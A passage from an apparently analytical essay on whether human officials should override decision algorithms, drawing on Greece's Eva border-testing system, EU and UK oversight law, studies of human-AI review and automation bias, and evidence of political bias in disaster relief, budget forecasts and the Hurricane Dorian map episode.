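Only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected, so a single positive test could make a rarely tested country look dangerous. Eva therefore moved each group's estimate towards the average for all groups. If $x$ of $n$ recent tests were positive and the average infection rate was $\bar r$, the estimate was

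$$\hat r = \frac{S}{S+n}\,\bar r + \frac{n}{S+n}\cdot\frac{x}{n},$$

where $S$ sets how strongly the average counts. Suppose the average is 0.2 percent and $S$ is 200. A country with 1 positive in 50 tests has a raw rate of 2 percent but an estimate of only 0.56 percent. With 40 positives in 2,000 tests, the raw rate is the same but the estimate is about 1.8 percent.

Eva also had to divide its tests between two aims. Testing the groups with the highest estimated infection rates finds the most infections today (exploitation). But if Eva had tested only those groups, it would soon have had no recent results for the others and could have missed a sudden outbreak among them. It therefore used some tests on groups whose infection rates were uncertain (exploration).

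Some officials at first considered the exploratory tests wasteful. If they had cancelled them, they would probably have found a few more infections that day, but the estimates at every port would later have been worse. An override can therefore look successful to the official who makes it while reducing the information everyone needs for later decisions.

Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, who designed Eva, explain in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* how it avoided exploring too much. A system that ignored tests still at the laboratory would keep sampling the same uncertain groups until the results came back. Using data for 1 September, they calculated that such a system would have tested more than half of the travellers from a country with about 0.5 infections per 1,000, but only about 30 percent of those from a country with 2.9. Eva instead treated pending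 tests as if they had already reduced its uncertainty, and tested almost everyone from the country with the higher rate.

They also rejected a more complex machine-learning method because its estimates were unstable. Adding one positive test from one country lowered the method's estimate for a second country by 81 percent and raised its estimate for a third sixfold. Officials who see such jumps in normal operation are unlikely to recognise a real fault.

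In August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules that allocated tests by each country's reported cases, deaths or share of positive tests. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) gives the same figures for the version published in *Nature*. In October, when fewer people travelled and Greece could test a larger share of them, Eva found only 1.36 times as many as random testing would have, and 1.09 to 1.14 times as many as the country rules.

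These are estimates by the people who built Eva, since Greece did not run the other policies alongside it. They estimated what the other policies would have found from the infection rates among the travellers Eva tested. The country rules probably did worse partly because the statistics were late. Changes in a country's reported cases most commonly appeared nine days after changes among travellers.

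Eva alone chose which travellers to test, but officials set the number of tests available at each port. They also decided which countries to "grey-list", requiring travellers from them to show a negative test before arrival. Eva estimated infection rates and suggested candidates, but grey-listing a country cut travel from it by about 39 percent, so the decision also involved tourism and diplomacy. The designers considered a fixed cut-off, but officials preferred some flexibility. They could accept Eva's estimate for a country and still decline to grey-list it.

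Eva beat several simple rules that a government might have adopted instead. Nobody compared its choices of travellers with those of officials, so its results don't show that officials would have chosen badly.

### How one override affects a whole network

Greece relied on 32 laboratories, and officials preferred to have a single laboratory serve each port, partly so that a backlog at one would not spread to others. The designers also planned to use no more than 80 percent of each laboratory's capacity. Suppose a laboratory can process 100 samples a day. In the simplest model of a queue, where samples arrive at random and processing times vary, the average time to a result is

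$$\frac{1}{100-\text{samples arriving per day}} \text{ days}.$$

With 80 samples a day, results take a little over an hour. With 95 they take almost five hours, and with 99 they take a full day. An official who sends 15 extra samples a day to a laboratory that already receives 80 therefore makes everyone wait about four times as long for results. In a system like Eva, late results also make every port choose which travellers to test using older information.

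An override at one clinic can cause shortages at others. Suppose a depot has 1,000 treatments for ten clinics that each need 100. One manager fears an outbreak and overrides the software to order 200. If the depot fills her order, the other nine clinics get about 89 each. If each of them orders 120 next month to be safe and she orders 200 again, the depot will receive orders for 1,280 treatments, although the number of patients hasn't changed. A forecasting model that learns from orders would then predict higher demand. Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect, because small changes in demand cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain.

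The manager may have been right about her own clinic. If it had a 30 percent chance of needing all the extra treatments, it would treat 30 more patients on average, but the other clinics would turn away 100. An override can therefore pass the break-even test for one clinic and still fail it for the whole network. The manager is the best person to report the possible outbreak, but someone who can see what all ten clinics need should decide what to send.

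### Resilience and fair access

A plan that makes the best use of supplies on an ordinary day can work badly in an emergency. Eva's designers left a fifth of laboratory capacity unused, even though tests were scarce, so that the laboratories could work quickly and cope with disruption. An algorithm designed only to find as many infections as possible would have used that capacity. The designers chose the 80 percent limit by intuition, and 75 or 85 percent might also have been reasonable.

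An official may be right to reject an efficient plan because it leaves out a risk. Suppose one large depot costs 1 million a year less to run than two small ones, but each year there is a 5 percent chance that a flood will close it and cause a loss of 40 million. The expected loss is 2 million a year, so if two depots would avoid it, they are the cheaper choice. An algorithm that ignores floods will still recommend the single depot. An official who overrides it is correcting a factual omission, and engineers can check her estimate of the flood risk.

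Other trade-offs depend on values. When Greek officials chose which laboratories would serve which ports, they were reluctant to put a monetary value on finding an additional infection. Bastani and colleagues therefore built a tool that let the officials compare designs. Increasing the number of links between ports and laboratories from 31 to 43 raised shipping costs proportionally but only slightly increased the number of infections found. Even the design with the fewest links left no port unstaffed. Officials could use their local experience to choose a design without first agreeing on that value.

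Fair access can also justify a less efficient plan. Suppose a vaccine costs 2 per person to deliver in the city and 10 on remote islands. Vaccinating 1,000 islanders uses money that could have vaccinated 5,000 people in the city, so 4,000 fewer people get the vaccine. An algorithm that maximises the number of vaccinations will send no vaccine to the islands while people in the city are still waiting. A minister can reasonably decide that islanders should not wait until last, and a more accurate forecast of demand wouldn't show that she was wrong. But if she redirects vaccines one shipment at a time, she can favour the islands that vote for her. Fixing a minimum share for every island before deliveries begin would protect islanders without giving her that opportunity.

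## Whether human reviewers catch an algorithm's errors

Judges, inspectors and stock managers usually override an algorithm because they think they know better, but lawmakers often want a person to have the final say in order to catch the algorithm's mistakes. This works only if reviewers can tell a wrong output from a right one.

### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's main rule on human oversight, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Developers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before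 anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in education or law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into products such as medical devices, the law firm CMS gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

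The high-risk list includes software that decides who gets public benefits (European Commission, *Essential Services*), software that dispatches ambulances or fire engines (EENA, *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*), and safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity (European Commission, *Critical Infrastructure*). A flood forecast that only advises a governor doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

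An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects individuals more directly by giving them the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them (Article 22). An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve every automated recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

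Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has given people the right to receive information about a significant automated decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result (Huq 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. A benefits claimant may therefore have fewer specific rights when an official approves an AI recommendation than when the decision is fully automated. That makes sense only if the official's review protects the claimant about as well as those rights would.

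Most of these rules protect individuals from algorithms. They barely address a minister who ignores a flood forecast, and Article 14 would even require developers to make ignoring it possible. An older British duty to make adequate inquiries, which Huq discusses, is more relevant. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, an education minister had ordered a council to reorganise its schools because he doubted that it could select pupils in time for the new school year. Lord Diplock considered that the minister had not properly checked whether it could. Huq argues that officials who rely heavily on AI should likewise have to check whether it is reliable. The same reasoning could apply to a minister who rejects a forecast without asking about its record. But courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, so a minister who asked the right questions and ignored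 the answers would probably not breach this duty.

### Green's two objections

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all other relevant information.

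Green's main objection is that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors. London police using live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In some experiments, explaining an algorithm's output, a popular remedy, made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green acknowledges that child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught many errors, but considers them an exception.

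Green also objects that a human reviewer makes a bad algorithm look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk tool, COMPAS, when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that can inform only decisions judges would have made anyway. He thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough to show to judges.

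Green is right that an agency should repair or drop a tool that needs constant correction. His argument is weaker for a tool that is nearly always right but occasionally fails badly, such as a flood model that works well for years until a river gauge freezes. An agency should keep such a model and have somebody watch it.

### Monitors who missed the largest errors

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people overseeing an algorithm correct its worst mistakes. They asked 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a maths test, on a scale of 0 to 100. Participants saw nine facts about each student and chose whether to receive an estimate from a statistical model or another person. For 108 participants, the estimate automatically became their answer. The other 184 could change it, and they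 earned more if they were accurate.

Participants who could change the estimates did so 63 percent of the time, so they were not simply approving what they saw. But their final answers were off by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 for those who could not. They changed only 60 percent of the worst quarter of estimates, which were off by at least 26 points, and 64 percent of the rest. When they changed one of the worst estimates, they also moved it less than they moved the others.

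This result is only limited evidence against human reviewers. The participants never found out whether their earlier answers had been right, and they saw only the same nine facts about each student that the model used. Those facts don't determine a test score, so even the best possible model will sometimes be far off, and a person who sees nothing else usually can't tell when. Similarly, staff in an emergency office can't correct a flood forecast that fails because a storm took an unlikely turn, but they can correct one that fails because of a frozen gauge, though only if somebody looks at the river. The experiment does give reason to doubt laws that have a person review an algorithm's output without giving her any other information.

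Sele and Chugunova also found an advantage. When participants could change the estimate, the share of choices in favour of the model rose from 66 to 73 percent. Suppose that officials use a model at these rates and that those who refuse it are off by 30 points. The average error without a right to make changes is

$$0.66\times17.4+0.34\times30\approx21.7,$$

and with that right it is

$$0.73\times18.0+0.27\times30\approx21.2.$$

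The officials' changes make the model's estimates worse, but allowing changes still helps overall because more officials use the model. If the officials who refuse the model are off by only 20 points, allowing changes does slightly more harm than good. However, the participants were choosing between two sources of advice, not between a model and their own judgement, so the increase in use could be quite different in a government office.

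### When a human and an AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best summary of the wider evidence. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it divides each difference in performance by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives Hedges' *g*. If test scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, a *g* of −0.23 would mean a loss of 2.3 points.

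| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |

At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Humans made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems the researchers studied.

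This is a problem for anyone who relies on human review. Giving a person the final say usually lowered accuracy when the algorithm was more accurate than the person, which is the situation officials are in if premise 1 is true. But the people in these experiments still did much better with the AI than without it, so a government that can't lawfully or politically let the algorithm decide should usually let its officials see the output.

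The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly unfair, because the researchers knew which one did better in each experiment, while a government has to choose beforehand. A loss of average accuracy also doesn't show how often a reviewer would prevent a rare disaster.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

People who rely on an automated system can make two kinds of mistake. They may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, as when an emergency official sees no flood warning and ignores a call about rising water. Or they may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Green cites research showing that experts make both mistakes, and that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

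Some inattention is understandable, because a reviewer who carefully checks 100 decisions will find nothing wrong in 98 of them if the system is right 98 percent of the time. Careful review may also do more harm than good. Suppose a system gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer rejects 80 percent of the wrong decisions but also 10 percent of the right ones. The table compares her with two reviewers who have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently of each other.

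| Who can reject a decision | Wrong decisions caught | Right decisions rejected | Net change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 16 | 98 | −82 |
| Either of two reviewers | 19 | 186 | −167 |
| Two reviewers, only if they agree | 13 | 10 | +3 |

The EU's face-matching rule corresponds to the second row, because a match fails if either person refuses to confirm it. That is sensible if a wrongful arrest is much worse than a missed match. For most other decisions the third row is better, although two reviewers looking at the same screen will probably make many of the same mistakes.

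Review may also get worse over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken the skills needed to do it. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to check it, which is often harder than making the prediction themselves. A duty officer who has only ever approved the model's figure might not notice an absurd forecast. It is unclear how quickly officials lose such skills, but an agency could slow the loss by having staff record their own estimates before seeing the model's. Green cites evidence that making a preliminary judgement can also help people use an algorithm's advice better.

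### Who gets the blame

An algorithm can also influence officials by changing what happens to them if they are wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated this effect from the effect of new information. Judges in Kentucky could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but it did not change how risk was calculated.

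After the change, judges let such defendants off money bail about 50 percent more often. Some of the increase may have come from the new policy requiring judges to consider risk levels, which some had previously ignored. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the high-risk threshold. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was already obvious.

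Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the state's advice. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since judges might also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted.

The same protection could help a governor make a good decision. If she evacuates 30,000 people and no flood comes, she can point to the plan that recommended it. But the protection would also discourage her from overriding a forecast she had good reason to doubt, because she would face the blame alone if she were wrong.

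The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described how blame can also shift from a technology to the nearest human, even if that person had little control over what happened. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

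Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a man solely because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief himself said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, so a careful investigator would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches. The chief and the suppliers, not the detective, had chosen to use such a system.

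The two effects are compatible. Kentucky's policy specified what judges should do, so following it protected them from blame. A reviewer whose job is to catch errors has no such protection, because following a wrong output means failing at that job. Suppliers can avoid blame in a similar way. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), said that large developers are far too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often worse placed to find the risks.

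### Giving reviewers a better chance

Lee, Alvero and colleagues ran a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026). They built two similarly accurate models that gave different scores to more than 70 percent of applicants, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully increase an applicant's chance of admission, which counts against the idea that officials generally defer to an algorithm's scores. But the experiment doesn't show that the officers caught errors, because officers who never looked at the scores would have produced the same result, and admissions have no correct answer against which to check the scores.

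Reviewers may also do better if they find out when they were wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When participants received explanations of the AI's output but no feedback on the correct answers, the human-AI combination clearly did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* of −0.31). With both, it tended to do better (+0.30), though the range of plausible values included zero. Explanations may therefore help mainly when people can learn which ones to trust.

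None of the experiments randomly varied feedback, so something else about them might explain the difference. Still, the idea is consistent with how feedback differs between hurricane forecasters and bail judges.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits from human-AI teams. The benefits depended on training, how well the AI fitted into the work, and whether people trusted it to the right degree. But the studies usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients.

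Time and authority matter too, although the experiments provide less evidence about them. An office could truthfully report that a human makes every decision even if its officials have little of either. An official who has to approve 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. An official who needs her manager's permission to reject a recommendation has little real power to do so if the manager is judged on speed.

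### Review when someone complains

Human review may work better when it starts with a complaint from the person affected than when it is routine, even with the same reviewer. Suppose a system gets 20 of its 1,000 decisions wrong, and people contest 10 of the wrong decisions and 40 of the right ones. One in five contested decisions is then wrong, compared with one in fifty overall. A reviewer who rejects 80 percent of wrong decisions and 10 percent of right ones would correct 8 errors and introduce 4. If the same reviewer checked all 1,000 decisions, they would correct 16 errors and introduce 98.

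Complainants also bring facts to the reviewer. For example, a claimant may show that the system confused her with her sister. That evidence is close to Meehl's broken leg, and the reviewer needs no special skill to recognize it. This is a good reason to keep the right to contest a decision even after an official has approved it, but Article 22C does not preserve the right in that case.

Green replies that this puts the burden on people whom the system has already harmed, many of whom don't know their rights or can't afford to use them. In the example, 10 of the 20 never complain. Australia's Robodebt scandal and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed how much harm an agency can do while people try to get its decisions corrected. A right to contest therefore works best alongside random checks of uncontested decisions.

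Some people would want a human to hear their case even if this never changed the outcome. A hearing may be worth some loss of accuracy in a decision about one person's benefits. It is less relevant to a flood forecast, where 30,000 people need a decision by Wednesday morning. The government can hear them properly only before the storm, when it sets the threshold.

### Green's alternative

Green proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a report showing that the algorithm is suitable and that people can oversee it as the agency plans. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

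The agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, then consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. Green would rely mainly on a trustworthy algorithm when the decision needs little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. He would have people decide alone when the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. He would do the same in mixed cases unless careful research shows that the algorithm helps them.

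Green wants agencies to presume that human oversight doesn't work until they have evidence that it does, so his proposal is less favourable to human control than his criticism of algorithms might suggest. Someone who favours deferring to algorithms could accept that presumption and apply it to the governor's veto.

His scheme is harder to apply to the flood itself. The model is trustworthy, but deciding whether to evacuate frail residents needs discretion, so this is a mixed case. Taken literally, the scheme would have the governor decide without the model until research shows that it improves her decisions, which would be dangerous when the forecast is good. The difficulty disappears if the model supplies only the probability and a person or a legislature weighs the harms, as under the cost-loss rule. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task that it does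 better, but only three of their experiments tested this. The average result was slightly positive but could easily have been due to chance.

Green's burden of proof also has a drawback. An agency that spends two years testing an algorithm keeps using its old method in the meantime, which usually hasn't been tested either. If the bail judges who did worse than a points system are typical, the delay could harm more people than a hasty adoption would. It would be fairer to require the same evidence for both methods.

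An agency can test whether reviewers catch the kinds of errors it can anticipate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive measurements of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but not that anyone would press it in time. To test that, the agency could plant known errors in a training exercise, such as a gauge that reads zero during heavy rain. If staff caught 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between about 70 and 90 percent. That result might overstate how well they do in ordinary work, since people look harder for errors when they know they are in an exercise.

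When Green wrote, he found no policy that required agencies to test human reviewers and algorithms together before using them, so his proposal was untested. Councillors may also understand an agency's report no better than a caseworker understands a risk score. But they would have months to study it and could hire independent experts, and their decision would cover every later case. They could not catch an error as it happened, such as a frozen river gauge. The agency would still need someone on duty with the power to stop the system, preferably someone who had caught frozen gauges in an exercise.

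## Capture, error and corruption in human decisions

A duty officer who can stop a faulty flood model can also stop a sound one, and so can a governor who wants to protect a donor's riverside hotels. Premise 4 is that the people who hold this power are open to capture and corruption, and that the algorithm is less so. Plenty of evidence supports the first claim, but it combines four faults that need different remedies.

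| Fault | In the governor's case | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | She underestimates how fast the water will rise | Better information and feedback |
| Inconsistency | Her deputy would have evacuated on the same forecast | A common rule, or several independent opinions |
| Electoral incentives | She fears that voters will punish a needless evacuation | A threshold agreed well before the storm |
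| Capture or bribery | Her donor asks her to keep the hotels open | Disclosure, audits and prosecution |

Training won't stop a bribe, and prosecuting officials for honest mistakes would mostly teach them to avoid making decisions.

### Honest error and inconsistency

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reviewed the evidence on human error in a 2024 article, which the blog Conversable Economist summarises. In the median study comparing statistical formulas with clinicians, the formulas were right 73 percent of the time and the clinicians 68 percent. That difference amounts to 50 more correct answers per 1,000 cases, and it can arise without any dishonesty by the clinicians.

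*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found far larger inconsistency among judges in American immigration courts. In Miami, Colombians seeking asylum had a 5 percent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the same building. At least one of the two must often have been wrong, though the figures don't show which.

The two faults combine in a simple way. If an office's estimates are off by a fixed amount on average (bias) and also vary around that average (scatter), the typical error is

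$$\sqrt{\text{bias}^2+\text{scatter}^2}.$$

Suppose engineers forecast a river's crest 20 cm too low on average, with a scatter of 40 cm around that average. Their typical error is about 45 cm. Telling them all to add 20 cm would reduce the error to 40 cm. Averaging four independent estimates would halve the scatter but leave the bias, for a typical error of 28 cm. A formula has no scatter, since it gives the same answer to the same inputs, but if that answer is always 50 cm too low, its error is larger than the engineers' typical 45 cm.

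### Politics in disaster relief

In the United States, a governor asks the president to declare a disaster, and federal relief follows only if the president agrees. The Stafford Act, which governs the process, gives the president no firm criteria. Garrett and Sobel (2002), in *The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments*, tested whether politics influenced the decisions, using data on all 50 states from 1991 to 1999. They measured a state's importance to a president seeking re-election as

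$$\text{electoral votes}\times\left[1-4(X-0.5)^2\right],$$

where $X$ is the share of presidential elections since 1956 that Democrats had won there. A state with 20 electoral votes scores 20 if Democrats won half the time, but only 7.2 if they won 90 percent of the time.

Garrett and Sobel found that presidents declared more disasters in states with higher scores, even after allowing for the number of disasters private insurers recorded. They found no sign that presidents favoured governors or members of Congress from their own party.

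Congress separately influenced how much money followed. After allowing for insurance claims and Red Cross aid, a state received about $31 million more in relief for each House member it had on the subcommittees that oversee FEMA, the federal emergency agency. From results like these, Garrett and Sobel calculated that politics rather than need accounted for 44.5 percent of all payments.

Later researchers often repeat that figure, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that politics had some effect. The calculation multiplies the extra money per seat by the number of seats, so it treats each seat as bringing in the same sum whether the state had an earthquake or a snowstorm. Members might also seek these seats because their states have many disasters. Garrett and Sobel tested for this and found no clear sign of it, but such a test can miss a moderate effect. Insurance claims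 are also an imperfect measure of damage to roads and public buildings, which FEMA helps to repair.

Need still seems to matter most in whether a president declares a disaster. The political scientist Andrew Reeves, in Harvard Magazine's *The Politics of Disaster*, calls it the best predictor "bar none", and thinks politics matters in marginal cases, such as a 1994 deep freeze in Michigan that brought less than $6 million in aid. If he is right, replacing the president's judgement with a fixed trigger would change few decisions about major disasters.

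Disaster aid distributed for political reasons can still help the places that receive it. In *Do Politics Shape Economic Recovery through Federal Disaster Assistance?*, Arora, Khaitan and Tran used the closeness of county votes to isolate the effect of federal aid from 2003 to 2021. They estimate that each dollar of aid added $1.79 to $1.98 to the local economy in the following year, though it might have had a larger effect in a county with greater need.

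### Voters who reward relief but not preparedness

Elections can distort decisions even if a president treats every state alike. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending beforehand to reduce the damage.

They studied how votes and spending changed within about 3,100 counties over five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000 of relief. Voters rewarded direct payments to individuals, but preparedness spending and relief that benefited a community as a whole, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect on votes.

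Preparedness spending nevertheless appears to have saved more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimate that 1 percent more preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. Nationally, that would have cost $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million of damage, or about $7 for each dollar spent. Including later years raises the benefit to about $15. The $7 estimate could plausibly be anything from under $2 to about $13, but even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. Governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save somewhat less than the average one. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

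Flood barriers and evacuations are also preparedness. If the governor orders an evacuation and the river stays low, voters see the expense and disruption, but if she doesn't and the river floods, she can hand out relief. A governor who wants to be re-elected therefore has a reason to reject a sound forecast even if no donor asks her to. Legislators face the same voters, so giving them the decision wouldn't remove the incentive. But they may find it easier to agree on a threshold for acting in a dry year than she does to order an evacuation when a flood is forecast.

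Politicians may also be misjudging the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on research from 2022, reports that voters care more about preparedness than legislators typically assume. This doesn't contradict the county results, because people can support a programme and still not vote for the party that funded it. To the extent that politicians neglect preparedness because they misread their voters, they are making an honest mistake, and better polling would help more than taking away their powers.

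### Optimism in budget forecasts

Politicians sometimes control the forecast as well as the decision. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared governments' own forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so at longer horizons.

| Years ahead | Budget balance too high by (percent of GDP) | Growth too high by (percentage points) |
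|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Much of the error in the budget forecasts comes from overestimating growth. When growth fell 1 point short of the forecast, the budget balance fell short by about half a point. Overestimating growth by 1.8 points would therefore explain roughly 0.9 points of the 1.5-point budget error at three years.

If forecasters were merely uncertain, their forecasts would be too high about as often as too low, so persistent optimism suggests another cause. That cause needn't be dishonesty. Frankel points out that some officials may publish an ambitious target hoping to restrain spending, knowing that they will probably miss it. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were instead too pessimistic about their budgets.

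Governments' behavior under a binding rule matters most for premise 4. The euro area's Stability and Growth Pact capped budget deficits at 3 percent of GDP. Countries subject to the cap made even more over-optimistic forecasts than other countries did, and Frankel concludes that their leaders met the target by adjusting forecasts instead of policies. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up paper, reports that until the crisis of 2010 most euro countries kept forecasting deficits below the cap, even in years when their actual deficits exceeded it.

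A state could make the same mistake with floods. Suppose it required the governor to evacuate when the forecast chance of a flood reached 10 percent, but left her in charge of the forecasting office. She could no longer ignore a forecast of 12 percent, but she could press the office to report 9 percent. That would be worse than having no rule, because without one her refusal to evacuate would at least be public. Chile insulates its official forecasts from politicians, and those forecasts had no optimistic bias.

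### The Hurricane Dorian map

On 1 September 2019, President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit harder than expected. Twenty minutes later, the National Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, tweeted that Dorian would not affect the state. On 4 September, Trump showed reporters a forecast map on which someone had extended the storm's possible path into Alabama with a marker pen. On 6 September, NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, issued an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham tweet. Dorian made landfall in North Carolina the same day.

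The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) reports that the Birmingham forecasters had not set out to contradict the president. Four people had called to ask about Dorian before he tweeted, and the forecasters testified that they hadn't seen his tweet. NOAA issued its statement because the White House's acting chief of staff asked the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes NOAA, for a correction or an explanation. The inspector general concluded that the Birmingham staff had acted properly, and warned that NOAA's rebuke could discourage forecasters from giving clear safety messages in future.

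NOAA had a small technical point when it said that the Birmingham office had spoken in absolute terms, because some official maps still gave parts of Alabama a chance of tropical-storm winds. The forecasters had turned that chance into a plain "no" because residents were asking whether to worry. The inspector general did not rule on the science. But if the department had wanted to correct a misleading forecast, it would not have waited five days for a request from the White House.

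In *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*, NOAA's own ruling, Volz (2020) accepted an outside panel's finding that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its communications director, Julie Roberts, had intentionally, knowingly or recklessly broken its ethics code. Both had thought the statement a bad idea and had twice recommended removing the reference to Birmingham, but they issued it under pressure from people outside NOAA, whom the code didn't cover. The panel rejected a separate allegation that NOAA had improperly limited what scientists could tell the press.

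The checks worked less well after the findings. Jacobs denied breaking the policy, and NOAA's acting chief scientist regretted that nobody had recommended a punishment for him, according to the American Institute of Physics. Government Executive's *IG* (2020) reports that the inspector general accused the Commerce Department of obstructing publication of her full report, which the department denied. In October 2025 the Senate confirmed Jacobs as head of NOAA in a single vote on 107 nominees, according to The Hill's *‘Sharpiegate’ meteorologist confirmed as NOAA chief*. He had told senators that he would handle a similar situation differently, according to Eos' *Sharpiegate Scientist Takes the Helm at NOAA*.

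A ban on overriding forecasts would not have prevented any of this. The Hurricane Center's track forecasts for Dorian were more accurate than its five-year average, and nobody changed them. The political pressure affected what the agency told the public about the forecasts. The first correction to the public also came from human discretion, when a forecaster noticed that several callers had the same worry and decided to answer everyone at once.

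### Discretion and corruption in procurement

Bribery is hard to measure because the people involved hide it. Some of the best evidence comes from public procurement (government purchases of goods and building work), and much of that evidence is from Italy.

In *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) compared what Italian public bodies paid for the same standardised goods. They distinguished active waste, which benefits the official, such as through a bribe, from passive waste, which benefits nobody and may come from poor skills or cumbersome rules. They attributed 83 percent of the waste to passive waste, so ending all bribery would have left most of the overspending in place.

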